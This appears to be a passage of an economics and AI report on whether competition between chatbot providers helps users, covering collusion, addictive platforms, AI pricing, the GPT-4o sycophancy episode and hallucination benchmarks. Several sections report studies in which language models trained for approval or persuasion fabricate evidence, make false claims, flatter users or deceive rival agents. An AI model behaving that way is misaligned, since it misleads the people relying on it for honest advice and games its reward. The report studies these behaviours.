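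The theorem still limits a user's loss if she overlooks small differences between providers. Suppose she switches providers only if another is better by more than $t$. The same proof shows that she loses at most $t$ or $2\varepsilon$, whichever is larger. A hospital that notices only differences of more than 5 percentage points could lose at most 5 points, as long as $2\varepsilon$ is no larger than that.

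Systematic mistakes in how users judge providers are much worse than imprecise judgments. If users prefer the chatbot that sounds most confident or agrees with them most, a provider that offers honest advice may not attract any users, and the proof fails at its first step. Providers that train their models for users' approval would then be competing on confidence and agreement instead of honest advice.

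Choosing a strategy is hard for providers too. Yachbes and Tardos cite research showing that computing even one sender's best response to its rivals is intractable in general, so real companies would have to find good strategies by trial and error. They can also change their AI models after users have chosen them, while the theory assumes that each provider commits to one. Collina and colleagues expect theoretical models without this commitment to become more relevant as AI systems remember more and change over time.

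### Collusion

If the market alignment condition holds exactly, providers can't all gain from an agreement not to compete by offering less biased advice if that agreement hurts the user, because the weighted average of their payoffs falls whenever the user's payoff does. In the treatment example, the two makers could agree to recommend B to a random half of patients and A to the rest. Each would then get 0.65, less than the 0.70 each gets when advice is honest.

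This argument fails if providers can pay each other. Suppose A's maker gains 0.4 when a patient takes A, and B's maker gains 0.15 when she takes B. The condition still holds, with more weight on B's maker. When a patient who needs B takes A instead, A's maker is better off by 0.3 and B's maker is worse off by 0.25. A payment of 0.27 from A's maker to B's would leave both better off and the patient worse off. A merger would have the same effect, because the combined company would recommend A to everyone. Competition policy therefore matters even in a market that meets the condition.

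Fish and colleagues found that language models can learn to collude on prices, and *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that optimizing the agents' instructions makes the collusion more stable. But all sellers gain from high prices, so their shared interest is more like a bias that providers share than like the opposing interests in the treatment example. These results are therefore weak evidence that rival advisers with opposing interests would collude.

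### Markets with few providers

Two providers are enough if their biases are opposed, but a few providers may not cover every relevant interest. If there is a third treatment whose maker has no chatbot, even the best mix of the other two makers' interests gives their treatments a value that is 0.1 too high. The guarantee then allows a loss of up to 0.1, which is as large as the difference between the better and the worse treatment in the example.

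Collina and colleagues also suggest that the condition could arise by accident. If developers all try to match the user's interests and their errors are random, those errors tend to cancel out. But with two treatments and two kinds of patient, the paper's formula requires more than 1,000 independently trained models to be 95% sure that the average is within 0.05 of every true value. This is a worst-case bound, so fewer would probably be enough in practice. However, real developers often use similar data and methods, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Simple averaging also did poorly in the film test, which suggests that errors don't reliably cancel out.

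A small market is a bigger problem when providers know different things. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) studies senders who each reveal information about their own proposal, hoping the receiver will choose it. They reveal more as their number grows, but reveal everything only in the limit of infinitely many senders. In Collina and colleagues' original model, every provider has the same information, so any of them can expose what another hides. Their model with many users drops this assumption and has a weaker guarantee. Users do about as well as they would with an aligned provider that had only the information that all the relevant providers share. If only B's maker has the results of a trial that went badly, its rival can't win patients by revealing them.

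## Language models trained to win over an audience

If users reward the chatbot that sounds best instead of the one that serves them best, providers have a reason to train their models for approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found that language models that learned to win over a simulated audience usually also made more unsupported or inflammatory claims. They blame market competition, but a monopolist can train for approval too, and their experiment doesn't separate the effect of competition from the effect of training for approval.

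### Training on what the audience prefers

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have about 8 billion parameters each. The models had three tasks:

- For sales, they wrote a one-paragraph pitch based on the Amazon description of an electronics product.
- For elections, they wrote a short campaign speech based on a candidate's biography.
- For social media, they turned a news article into a post designed to get likes.

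The instructions for every task told the model to stay faithful to its source.

GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, simulated an audience of 20 characters with short biographies, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages, commented on them and had to choose one.

The researchers used two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model wrote competing drafts for each source, and the researchers trained it to write more like the draft that most of the audience preferred. In *text feedback*, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, hoping it would learn which parts of a message worked. Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new sources per task. The table shows how often the trained model won.

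| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.1% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | 55.4% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.4% |

A model that had learned nothing would win 50% of the time. El and Zou report how far the win rate exceeds 50%, so the "7.5% engagement boost" in their abstract means that the trained model won 57.5% of contests, not that posts got 7.5% more likes.

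### How much the harm increased

A larger OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The table shows the share of messages it flagged.

| Harm | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
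| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populism (elections) | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Harmful encouragement (social media) | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The rate rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it changed the reported death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

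Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. The largest relative increase, 188.6% for Qwen's social media disinformation, was from about 17 flagged posts to 49 out of 1,024. Llama's flagged posts fell from about 80 to 57, and it also won more contests than before.

Two of the three results in the abstract combine figures from different models or training methods. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the rise in deception from Llama with text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's misrepresentation by only 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain of 4.9 points with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism. With the same training method, Llama's disinformation rose 26.2% and its populism 8.5%. The third result, on social media,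 uses only figures from Qwen with text feedback. Correct pairs would still show gains alongside harm, so this is more a presentation error than a reason to reject the finding.

A more serious problem with the 14.0% figure is that the whole increase comes from one run of the judge. El and Zou averaged three runs, and in the other two, the judge flagged 2.54% of Llama's pitches both before and after training.

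The questions put to the judge were also narrower than their labels. "Disinformation" meant any number or statistic that wasn't in the source, which included true statistics from elsewhere but missed false claims without numbers. "Populism" meant charged phrases such as "take back", which a candidate might use honestly. The misrepresentation question asked whether a pitch encouraged or excused unfair or deceptive business practices, not simply whether it contradicted the product description. El and Zou checked 20 verdicts per question by hand and agreed with 18 on every question except harmful encouragement, where they agreed with 16.

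### A second audience and a test with people

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by demographic profiles, such as a low-income 27-year-old man living in a city. The trained models again won over the audience, but harm rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populism increased for both models. On average, election disinformation didn't change and harmful encouragement fell slightly.

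The repeat also shows roughly how much the rates vary by chance. Before training, when neither audience could have affected the results, Llama's rate of social media disinformation was 7.8% in one set of experiments and 5.9% in the other. Training changed many of the rates by less than this 1.9-point difference. Qwen's increase in social media disinformation with text feedback looks more reliable, since it was 3.1 points with the first audience and 2.1 with the second.

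Larger sales gains didn't reliably come with more harm. With the first audience, Qwen's sales pitches barely improved, but its misrepresentation rose by 57% and 40% under the two training methods. With the second audience, Qwen won up to 57.8% of sales contests, while its misrepresentation rose by less than 10%. If success depended on dishonesty, the opposite pattern would be more likely.

The researchers also tested the sales pitches on people. Across 49 products, 38 participants compared pitches from Llama trained with text feedback with pitches from the untrained version, and chose which would make them more likely to buy. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. Each person made about 25 choices, but the statistical test treats all the choices as independent, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result.

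This is decent evidence that what wins over the simulated shoppers also wins over real ones, but it provides almost no evidence about deception. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would be misleading, so the preference must come mostly from honest pitches. Participants also didn't buy the products or find out whether the pitches were accurate. There was no human test for elections or social media. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know enough to punish invented claims, which could reduce the harm.

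### What a monopolist would do

Both drafts in the training stage came from the same model, although El and Zou describe their models as competing. A monopolist that tested two versions of an advertisement and kept the more popular one would produce the same training data. No rival adapted in response, so the experiment doesn't show the "race to the bottom" that El and Zou warn about.

Approval-seeking is likely to cause harm even without competition. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that people who rate a model's answers may prefer ones that agree with them, so training on their ratings can produce sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they like to hear. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that engagement is a poor guide to users' happiness because people's preferences are inconsistent,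 a problem that goes deeper than any one platform's incentives. Even a monopolist that sincerely wanted to please its users could therefore make the mistake of relying on engagement.

To find out what rivalry adds, researchers could train copies of one model under different conditions:

- One copy learns from drafts picked at random, which shows what the extra training does by itself.
- Another is the only seller. Customers see one pitch, decide whether to buy, and the model learns from the pitches that sell.
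- Two more copies work for rival sellers. Customers can buy from either or from neither, and both models retrain repeatedly as the other changes.

If the rivals' models invented more claims than the lone seller's model, the difference would be the effect of competition, and if there were no difference, approval-seeking would be enough to explain the harm. El and Zou's experiment includes none of these conditions.

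### When competition for attention makes services worse

Economic theory suggests that whether competition helps users depends on whether a seller can expand the market or only take customers from someone else. Ichihashi and Kim (2022) study this in *Addictive Platforms* with a model of platforms that earn money from users' time. Each platform chooses how addictive to be. A more addictive platform is worse to use overall but makes each extra minute more tempting, as an endless feed does. Users can see how addictive each platform is, decide which ones to join, and then divide their time between them. They prefer to join less addictive platforms, but they spend more time on the more addictive ones once they have joined.

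In their numerical example, $a$ hours on a platform with addictiveness $d$ are worth

$$u(a,d) = 1 - e^{-(a-d)}$$

to the user, and each hour costs her 0.5 because she could have done something else. Suppose she has half an hour a day. If there is only one platform, she spends the full half hour there even if it isn't addictive at all. The platform can't get any more of her time, so it has no reason to become addictive, and her net benefit is 0.143.

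Now suppose there are two platforms. If neither is addictive, she spends 15 minutes on each and gets 0.192, more than before because she has more variety. But if one platform raises its addictiveness to 0.05, she spends 16.5 minutes there and 13.5 on the other. The other platform has the same incentive, and both keep raising their addictiveness until she is about to quit one of them. With $T$ as her free time, that happens when

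$$2u(T/2,d) = u(T,d),$$

which gives $d = 0.05$. Each platform gets 15 minutes, exactly as it would if neither were addictive, but her net benefit has fallen to 0.112. That is less than she got from the single platform.

The result reverses if the user has a full hour to spend. She would spend only about 42 minutes on a single platform that wasn't addictive, so a monopolist makes its platform addictive enough to take up the whole hour. This leaves her no better off than if she had never joined. If there are two platforms, she can quit one and spend her time on the other, which limits how addictive they can be.

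| Free time | Platforms | Addictiveness | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | One | 0 | 0.143 |
| 30 minutes | Two | 0.05 | 0.112 |
| 60 minutes | One | 0.31 | 0 |
| 60 minutes | Two | 0.16 | 0.072 |

In this example, the second platform benefits her if she has more than about 49 minutes.

Rivalry therefore pushes platforms to be better, because users can go elsewhere, but also to be more addictive, because platforms can take users' time from each other. The second effect matters more when attention is scarce, and also when there are many platforms, at least if the first few moments on each one are valuable enough. Ichihashi and Kim show that in these cases users would be better off if one owner ran all the platforms and offered them as a bundle.

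If addictive features are expensive enough to develop, rival platforms are more addictive than jointly owned ones, regardless of how much time the user has. The rivals would make more money if they all agreed to limit how addictive their platforms are, because each is spending money to take users' time from the others.

In the 30-minute case, several levels of addictiveness would get a monopolist the user's full half hour, and Ichihashi and Kim assume that it picks the one she likes best. Their result that competition harms her depends on this generous assumption. If the monopolist picked the level she likes least, she would be better off with two platforms. They don't need the assumption when addictive features cost something to develop, because a monopolist then won't pay for features that bring it no extra time.

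### When competition for attention helps

Besides plentiful attention, other conditions make competition better for users in Ichihashi and Kim's model. If users can join only one platform, platforms have to compete to be chosen, and the winner isn't addictive at all. Competition also improves quality when the features that hold people's attention are ones they enjoy, such as better recommendations.

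A platform that charges a fixed price has no incentive to be addictive, because it earns nothing from extra minutes. But if users have no other use for their time, they are better off when competing platforms are free and addictive than when those platforms charge a fixed price. A user who quits an addictive platform benefits a lot from spending the freed time on another, so each platform has to offer her more to keep her.

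Limiting how long people can use the platforms can make them less addictive. But one person's limit doesn't change how a platform designs its service, so individual users have no reason to limit themselves for this purpose, and everyone has to do it together.

An addictive rival can also benefit users. In a different model, *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) shows that when one app becomes more addictive, another may respond by showing fewer ads. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), which models competition between content creators, finds that if all users are alike, making clickbait more costly to produce lowers the average quality of what they consume. This is apparently because competition has already eliminated creators' profits, so costlier clickbait leaves them less to spend on quality.

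In Ichihashi and Kim's model, competition protects users only because they recognize an addictive service before they join. Ichihashi and Kim note that the model doesn't suit people who can join a platform and then use it cautiously. It seems at least as poor a fit for people who don't recognize the danger beforehand, who would lose much of the benefit of having an alternative.

The theory also helps interpret El and Zou's experiment. Their shoppers have to buy one of two products, so a better pitch can only take a sale from the other seller. A company that owned both products would gain nothing by exaggerating the merits of either, so in that market rivalry would be the reason to exaggerate. But if shoppers could also buy nothing, a monopolist could increase its sales by misleading them. The experiment also leaves out much of what might make rivalry helpful, since shoppers can't refuse to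 buy, return a product or remember which seller lied.

### What later experiments add

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) come closest to the lone-seller condition in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey, with no defense lawyer arguing against them. The models could use only a fixed set of evidence, and their reward depended on how much they raised a simulated juror's belief that the defendant was guilty.

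Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model raised a skeptical juror's belief in guilt from 10% to about 59%. After training, it raised that belief to about 96%, but it also invented more than six pieces of evidence per trial instead of about one. The trained models also made more things up when they played someone showing a house or giving nutrition advice. So training a model to persuade can make it much less honest even when it has no rival.

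Competition could still lead models to give false information more often. Wei and colleagues found false information in nearly every trial after training with a skeptical juror, compared with 73% of trials after training with a neutral one. A rival might have a similar effect by making customers harder to win over.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for an effect of rivalry itself. Language models with no extra training wrote product listings in a simulated marketplace. They invented almost nothing when their product was distinctive, but much more when many merchants sold the same thing. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the claims they added were false, despite instructions to be honest. The study did not test a merchant that sells an ordinary product and has no rivals. Such a merchant would also have few impressive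 facts to advertise, and it might invent some even without competition.

Other kinds of pressure can have much the same effect as a rival. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) subjected simulated sellers to a price war, higher platform fees or debt, and found similar levels of deception in all three cases when customer ratings were the only safeguard. Adding warrants, a second safeguard, nearly eliminated deception under fees and debt but not in the price war, though the price war results varied a lot.

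Competition can also reduce quality when no agent is seeking approval. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), the agents got no feedback and didn't know how the market paid them. In one version, the market favored agents that used less text, and both text use and accuracy fell. This resembles ordinary cost-cutting more than flattery, and it wouldn't happen without selection between agents.

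Competition doesn't always lead to deception, and the results vary a lot between models. *Toolflation* (2026) studied AI agents that rewrite descriptions of software tools to attract buyers. With one seller model, the final descriptions contained several times as many unsupported claims as the originals, but with the other four, they stayed about as accurate as before.

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after seeing their results. One model's win rate rose from 12% to 56% when its instructions permitted deception, and it made more deceptive claims. But most of the agents' bids were deceptive before they had adapted, even without that permission, so learning from competition can explain only part of the deception.

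*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti et al., 2026) examines 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending machine businesses for a simulated year. It classifies 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, mostly for making false factual claims. An agent was more likely to send such an email if it had recently received one from the same rival, which suggests that bad behavior can spread between competitors. But the agents wrote to each other, not to customers, and many of the false claims may have been mistakes. The study also compares agents with and without rivals only on profit, so it doesn't show whether rivalry made them less honest.

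### Rewarding honesty as well as approval

Wei and colleagues tried several ways to keep their prosecutor models honest. Telling the models which tactics were unacceptable helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. Teaching them to recognize invented evidence made them almost perfect at spotting it but hardly changed how they argued. Subtracting points for each dishonest or coercive tactic worked better, cutting their number by more than half. The penalty also limited gains in persuasiveness, which rose by about 27% for the smaller model, compared with about 75% without it. If only one provider adopted the penalty, it could therefore lose users to a rival that didn't.

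A marketplace can weaken the incentive to lie by making dishonest sellers lose sales. Yang and colleagues designed a reputation score that falls when complaints exceed the number an honest seller would expect. Lost sales alone barely changed the models' behavior. When a fall in the score also triggered a persistent reminder for them to reconsider their recent changes, the share of false claims fell to about 20% or less for the two least truthful models. But buyers have to notice that a claim is false before they can complain. In the simulations, the score stopped working when genuine complaints became hard to distinguish from mistaken ones, which seems a particular risk for advice whose quality users can't judge.

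## The market for chatbots in 2025 and 2026

Several companies sell capable chatbots and replace their models every few months, and customers can leave whenever they like. If competition between learning algorithms helps users anywhere, it should help them here. Competition has clearly helped users on price and ability, though better technology accounts for much of the improvement. Its record is worse on qualities that users can't easily judge.

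### How fast prices have fallen

Most of the evidence on prices comes from businesses that build language models into their own software. They pay by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. Many buy through OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one connection.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years, or roughly 32-fold a year. Other estimates are much lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates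 that list prices for models with the same capability, speed and other features fell by 71% a year, or a factor of about 3.4, between early 2024 and October 2026.

The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Demirer and colleagues follow the cheapest model at each level of ability, which may have few users. Zhang and colleagues give more weight to popular models. Gundlach and colleagues count every token a model needs to finish a test. Newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so a lower price per token doesn't always make an answer cheaper.

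Buyers have taken most of the gain as better models instead of lower prices. The average price per token on OpenRouter stayed roughly constant during 2025, while the typical model in use improved. On a 0-to-1 benchmark index, the median token came from a model that scored 0.30 in January and 0.44 in December. The best model scored over 0.7, compared with 0.24 for GPT-4. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

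### How much of this is due to rivalry

Gundlach and colleagues try to separate the effect of competition on prices from that of technical progress by looking at open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Companies that host the same open model can't charge much more than it costs them, so a fall in its price mostly reflects better methods and cheaper hardware. If prices for closed models fall faster, shrinking profit margins may explain the difference. For example, if closed models got six times cheaper in a year and open ones five times cheaper, competition would account for a factor of 1.2. In their data, better algorithms account for a factor of about 3 a year, more than either hardware or competition.

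This probably understates the effect of competition, because companies also develop better algorithms to beat each other. In addition, a monopolist could keep the savings when its costs fall. If the cost of an answer falls from 10 cents to 1 cent and customers would pay 8 cents, a company with no rivals has little reason to charge 1 cent.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, gives competition a larger role. He finds a break in the price trend in May 2024 and interprets it as the point where competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices. The date is plausible, but a break in a trend can't show what caused the break. Du also finds that market concentration fell over three years, from about the level of a market split equally between two companies to about that of one split equally between five.

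Zhang and colleagues found that almost all of the improvement in value for money came from new models. Companies rarely cut the price of a model they already sell, so the competition looks quite different from Bertrand's price war. The average model got 14% cheaper per year after its launch, but when popular models are given more weight, prices rose by about 11%.

A company that stops improving its models therefore loses customers, even though its price stays the same. On OpenRouter, a typical leading model lost half its revenue share within 12 weeks of its launch period, and a year later it had about 4% of that share left. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of what it lost. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each stayed the best model available for about a year, but the best model has changed often since April 2024.

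Zhang and colleagues also ask whether this race leads companies to invest too much. When a company releases a better model, some of its extra profit comes from rivals, which is no gain to society. This encourages too much investment. But customers also get some of the benefit without paying for it, which encourages too little. With standard assumptions about demand and pricing, the ratio of the first effect to the second is

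$$\frac{1-s_0-s_f}{1-s_f},$$

where $s_f$ is the company's market share and $s_0$ is the share of free and other minor alternatives. For example, if the company has 12% of the market and the alternatives have 22%, the ratio is 0.66/0.88 = 0.75. Zhang and colleagues get about the same figure from their data. The ratio is always below 1 in this model, so companies invest too little. But the calculation counts only profits and the benefit to buyers, and leaves out any harm that a more capable model does to other people.

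Price competition is also far from complete. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores, yet in December 2025 they handled only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter. Either the closed models are better in ways that the benchmarks don't measure, or their makers can charge extra for familiarity and trust.

Buyers respond more strongly to price when products are more similar. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, finds that models priced 10% lower are used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. That comparison ignores quality, and expensive models tend to be better. Zhang and colleagues estimate a difference of about 7% for models of equal capability, though they warn that unmeasured quality may still make this figure too low. Demirer and colleagues find a difference of slightly more than 10% when several companies host the same model.

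### Who switches

A developer on OpenRouter can change models by editing one line of text, but many businesses don't divide their work between models. Demirer and colleagues also studied customers of Microsoft's cloud service and found that the share of firms using more than one model in a given month grew from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms still gave over 90% of their work to a single model. They seem to try a new model, then either move to it or go back.

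How quickly people switch models also depends on the task. Among programmers, a leading model loses half of its share in about nine weeks. For role-play it takes seven months, and for translation its share does not decline, presumably because older models already translate well enough.

OpenRouter attracts customers who want to be able to switch models, so these figures overstate how readily most buyers switch. Large companies with negotiated contracts switch more slowly, and the data exclude people who use a chatbot through its own app. Those people often get new models without doing anything, because the company changes the default for everyone. Habit therefore hurts them less than it would if they had to find each improvement themselves, though they get bad updates just as easily.

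### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together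 they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a small change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings have a weight of 30%, the honest answer scores higher, with 0.71 against 0.69. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, with 0.72 against 0.68. Training then pushes the model toward flattery in every conversation with scores like these.

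The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, although none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on the users' reactions and released it.

The A/B test failed here for much the same reason that such tests can undervalue exploration. It measured people's immediate reactions, while the benefit of exploration and the harm of flattery may appear later. OpenAI's earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives a similar explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

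OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to offer a choice of personalities.

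Neither post mentions competitors. As with El and Zou's experiment on training for approval, a monopolist that trained on users' ratings could have made the same mistake. Competition strengthens the incentive to train for approval if users choose the chatbot they enjoy most. It might also have made OpenAI reverse the update sooner, since annoyed users could switch to other chatbots. But the posts give no figures on users leaving, so the episode is weak evidence either way.

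### Whether people come back to a flatterer

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, including when those actions involved deceiving or manipulating someone.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

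So people preferred the advice that seems to have served them worse. This is stronger evidence than the GPT-4o episode because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random. But participants only said they would return, and nobody followed them for months to see whether they did. Someone who loses a friend after a chatbot has taken their side might eventually trust it less, but only if they connect the loss to the chatbot's advice.

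All 11 models leaned toward flattery. If that is because every provider gains from flattery, the market alignment condition fails. A provider could still advertise a blunter chatbot to people who know they want one. OpenAI does something similar by letting users choose a personality, but the people most harmed by flattery may be the least likely to turn it off.

### Ranking chatbots by votes

Users who can't judge chatbots themselves may rely on rankings. The best-known ranking in 2025 was Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine each model's score. A ranking like this should strengthen competition, because it lets a little-known company show that its model is good.

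*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Chatbot Arena ranking favored large companies. Some providers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions this way before releasing Llama 4.

Submitting many versions of a chatbot and using the best score raises a company's score even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score includes some luck, and the best of many scores is usually a lucky one. With 27 equally good versions, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above the true value. If the standard error is 10 points, the company gains about 20 points without improving anything. A company that submits only one version doesn't get this advantage.

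Access to data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. Training on such data improved results on similar questions by up to 112% in the researchers' own experiments. A provider that already has popular models can therefore use the ranking to learn what voters like, which creates a separate data feedback loop.

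The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. But even a fair vote would measure only which answer people prefer at first sight. The thumbs-up button measures roughly the same thing, so a company that trains its model to rank highly runs the same risk that OpenAI did.

### Models that guess

A chatbot that doesn't know a fact can say so or make something up. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models do each. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. In autumn 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon.

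A model with a high rate can still give few wrong answers overall if it gets most questions right, because the rate is a share of only the questions it didn't get right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, or 57% of those it didn't get right. Argon gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all questions, whatever its accuracy.

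Which kind of model is better depends on what a mistake costs. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $c$ and no answer is worth 0, then a model that has a probability $p$ of being right should answer only if

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

Artificial Analysis's net score sets $c$ at 1, so a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. For a lawyer who would lose nine times as much from an invented court case as she gains from a real one, the model should answer only if it is at least 90% sure. If wrong answers carried no penalty, the model should always answer, even when it has to guess.

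Many benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that this encourages companies to build models that attempt every question. When the firm introduced its test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly.

Some buyers are still better off with a model that guesses more. Suppose a cautious model knows the answers to 60% of questions and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest, which is 1.6% of all questions. Fable gets 79% right and 12% wrong. The cautious model is better only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

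It is hard to tell whether buyers reward caution. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that as the best models become more alike, competition is shifting toward cost, reliability and usefulness. Google's record is consistent with that shift. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports that in late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Less than a year later, Google had two models at about 4%. The testing firm has since changed its questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but that change seems unlikely to explain such a large drop.

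Google may have been responding to customers, or to a test that had just exposed the problem. But Fable's rate of about 57% suggests that the pressure on companies isn't very strong. Zhang and colleagues' estimates of what buyers want include capability, price and speed, but no separate measure of guessing.

Pressure may be weak partly because programming makes up about half of the classified use on OpenRouter. A programmer can often run the code to see whether it works, so a wrong attempt does little harm. Someone who asks about a drug interaction can't check the answer that way. Hospitals and law firms can test models on questions they know the answers to, and they have good reason to pay for caution. An individual user mostly sees a confident answer from one model and "I don't know" from another, and may well prefer the confident answer.

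### Paying for computation

Users also have trouble judging how much computation a model needs to answer a question. A model can often give a better answer if it uses more computation, by reasoning for longer or by writing several answers and choosing the best. This is called test-time compute. Businesses that rent models usually pay for every token, including reasoning they never see, so a provider earns more when its model generates more tokens.

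*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can lead to waste even when providers compete. In its example, two providers diagnose patients, and each can use a little computation or a lot. Both charge 25% more than their costs, and each percentage point of accuracy is worth 2 cents to the user.

| Provider and computation | Accuracy | Cost | Price | User's net benefit | Provider's profit | Total benefit |
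|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, little | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| First, a lot | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |
| Second, little | 50% | $0.50 | $0.63 | $0.38 | $0.13 | $0.50 |
| Second, a lot | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | –$10.60 | $2.50 | –$8.10 |

Society is best off when the first provider uses little computation. But the provider makes four times as much profit by using a lot, and users stay because the second provider can offer them at most 38 cents. Users pay an extra 94 cents for accuracy they value at 40 cents.

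Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that this happens in general when users always choose the best offer. The provider that can offer the most value wins every user, then uses as much computation as it can while still matching the best offer its closest rival could make. A stronger rival would therefore help users. If the second provider could offer $0.60, the first would have to go back to using little computation, and users would get $1.09.

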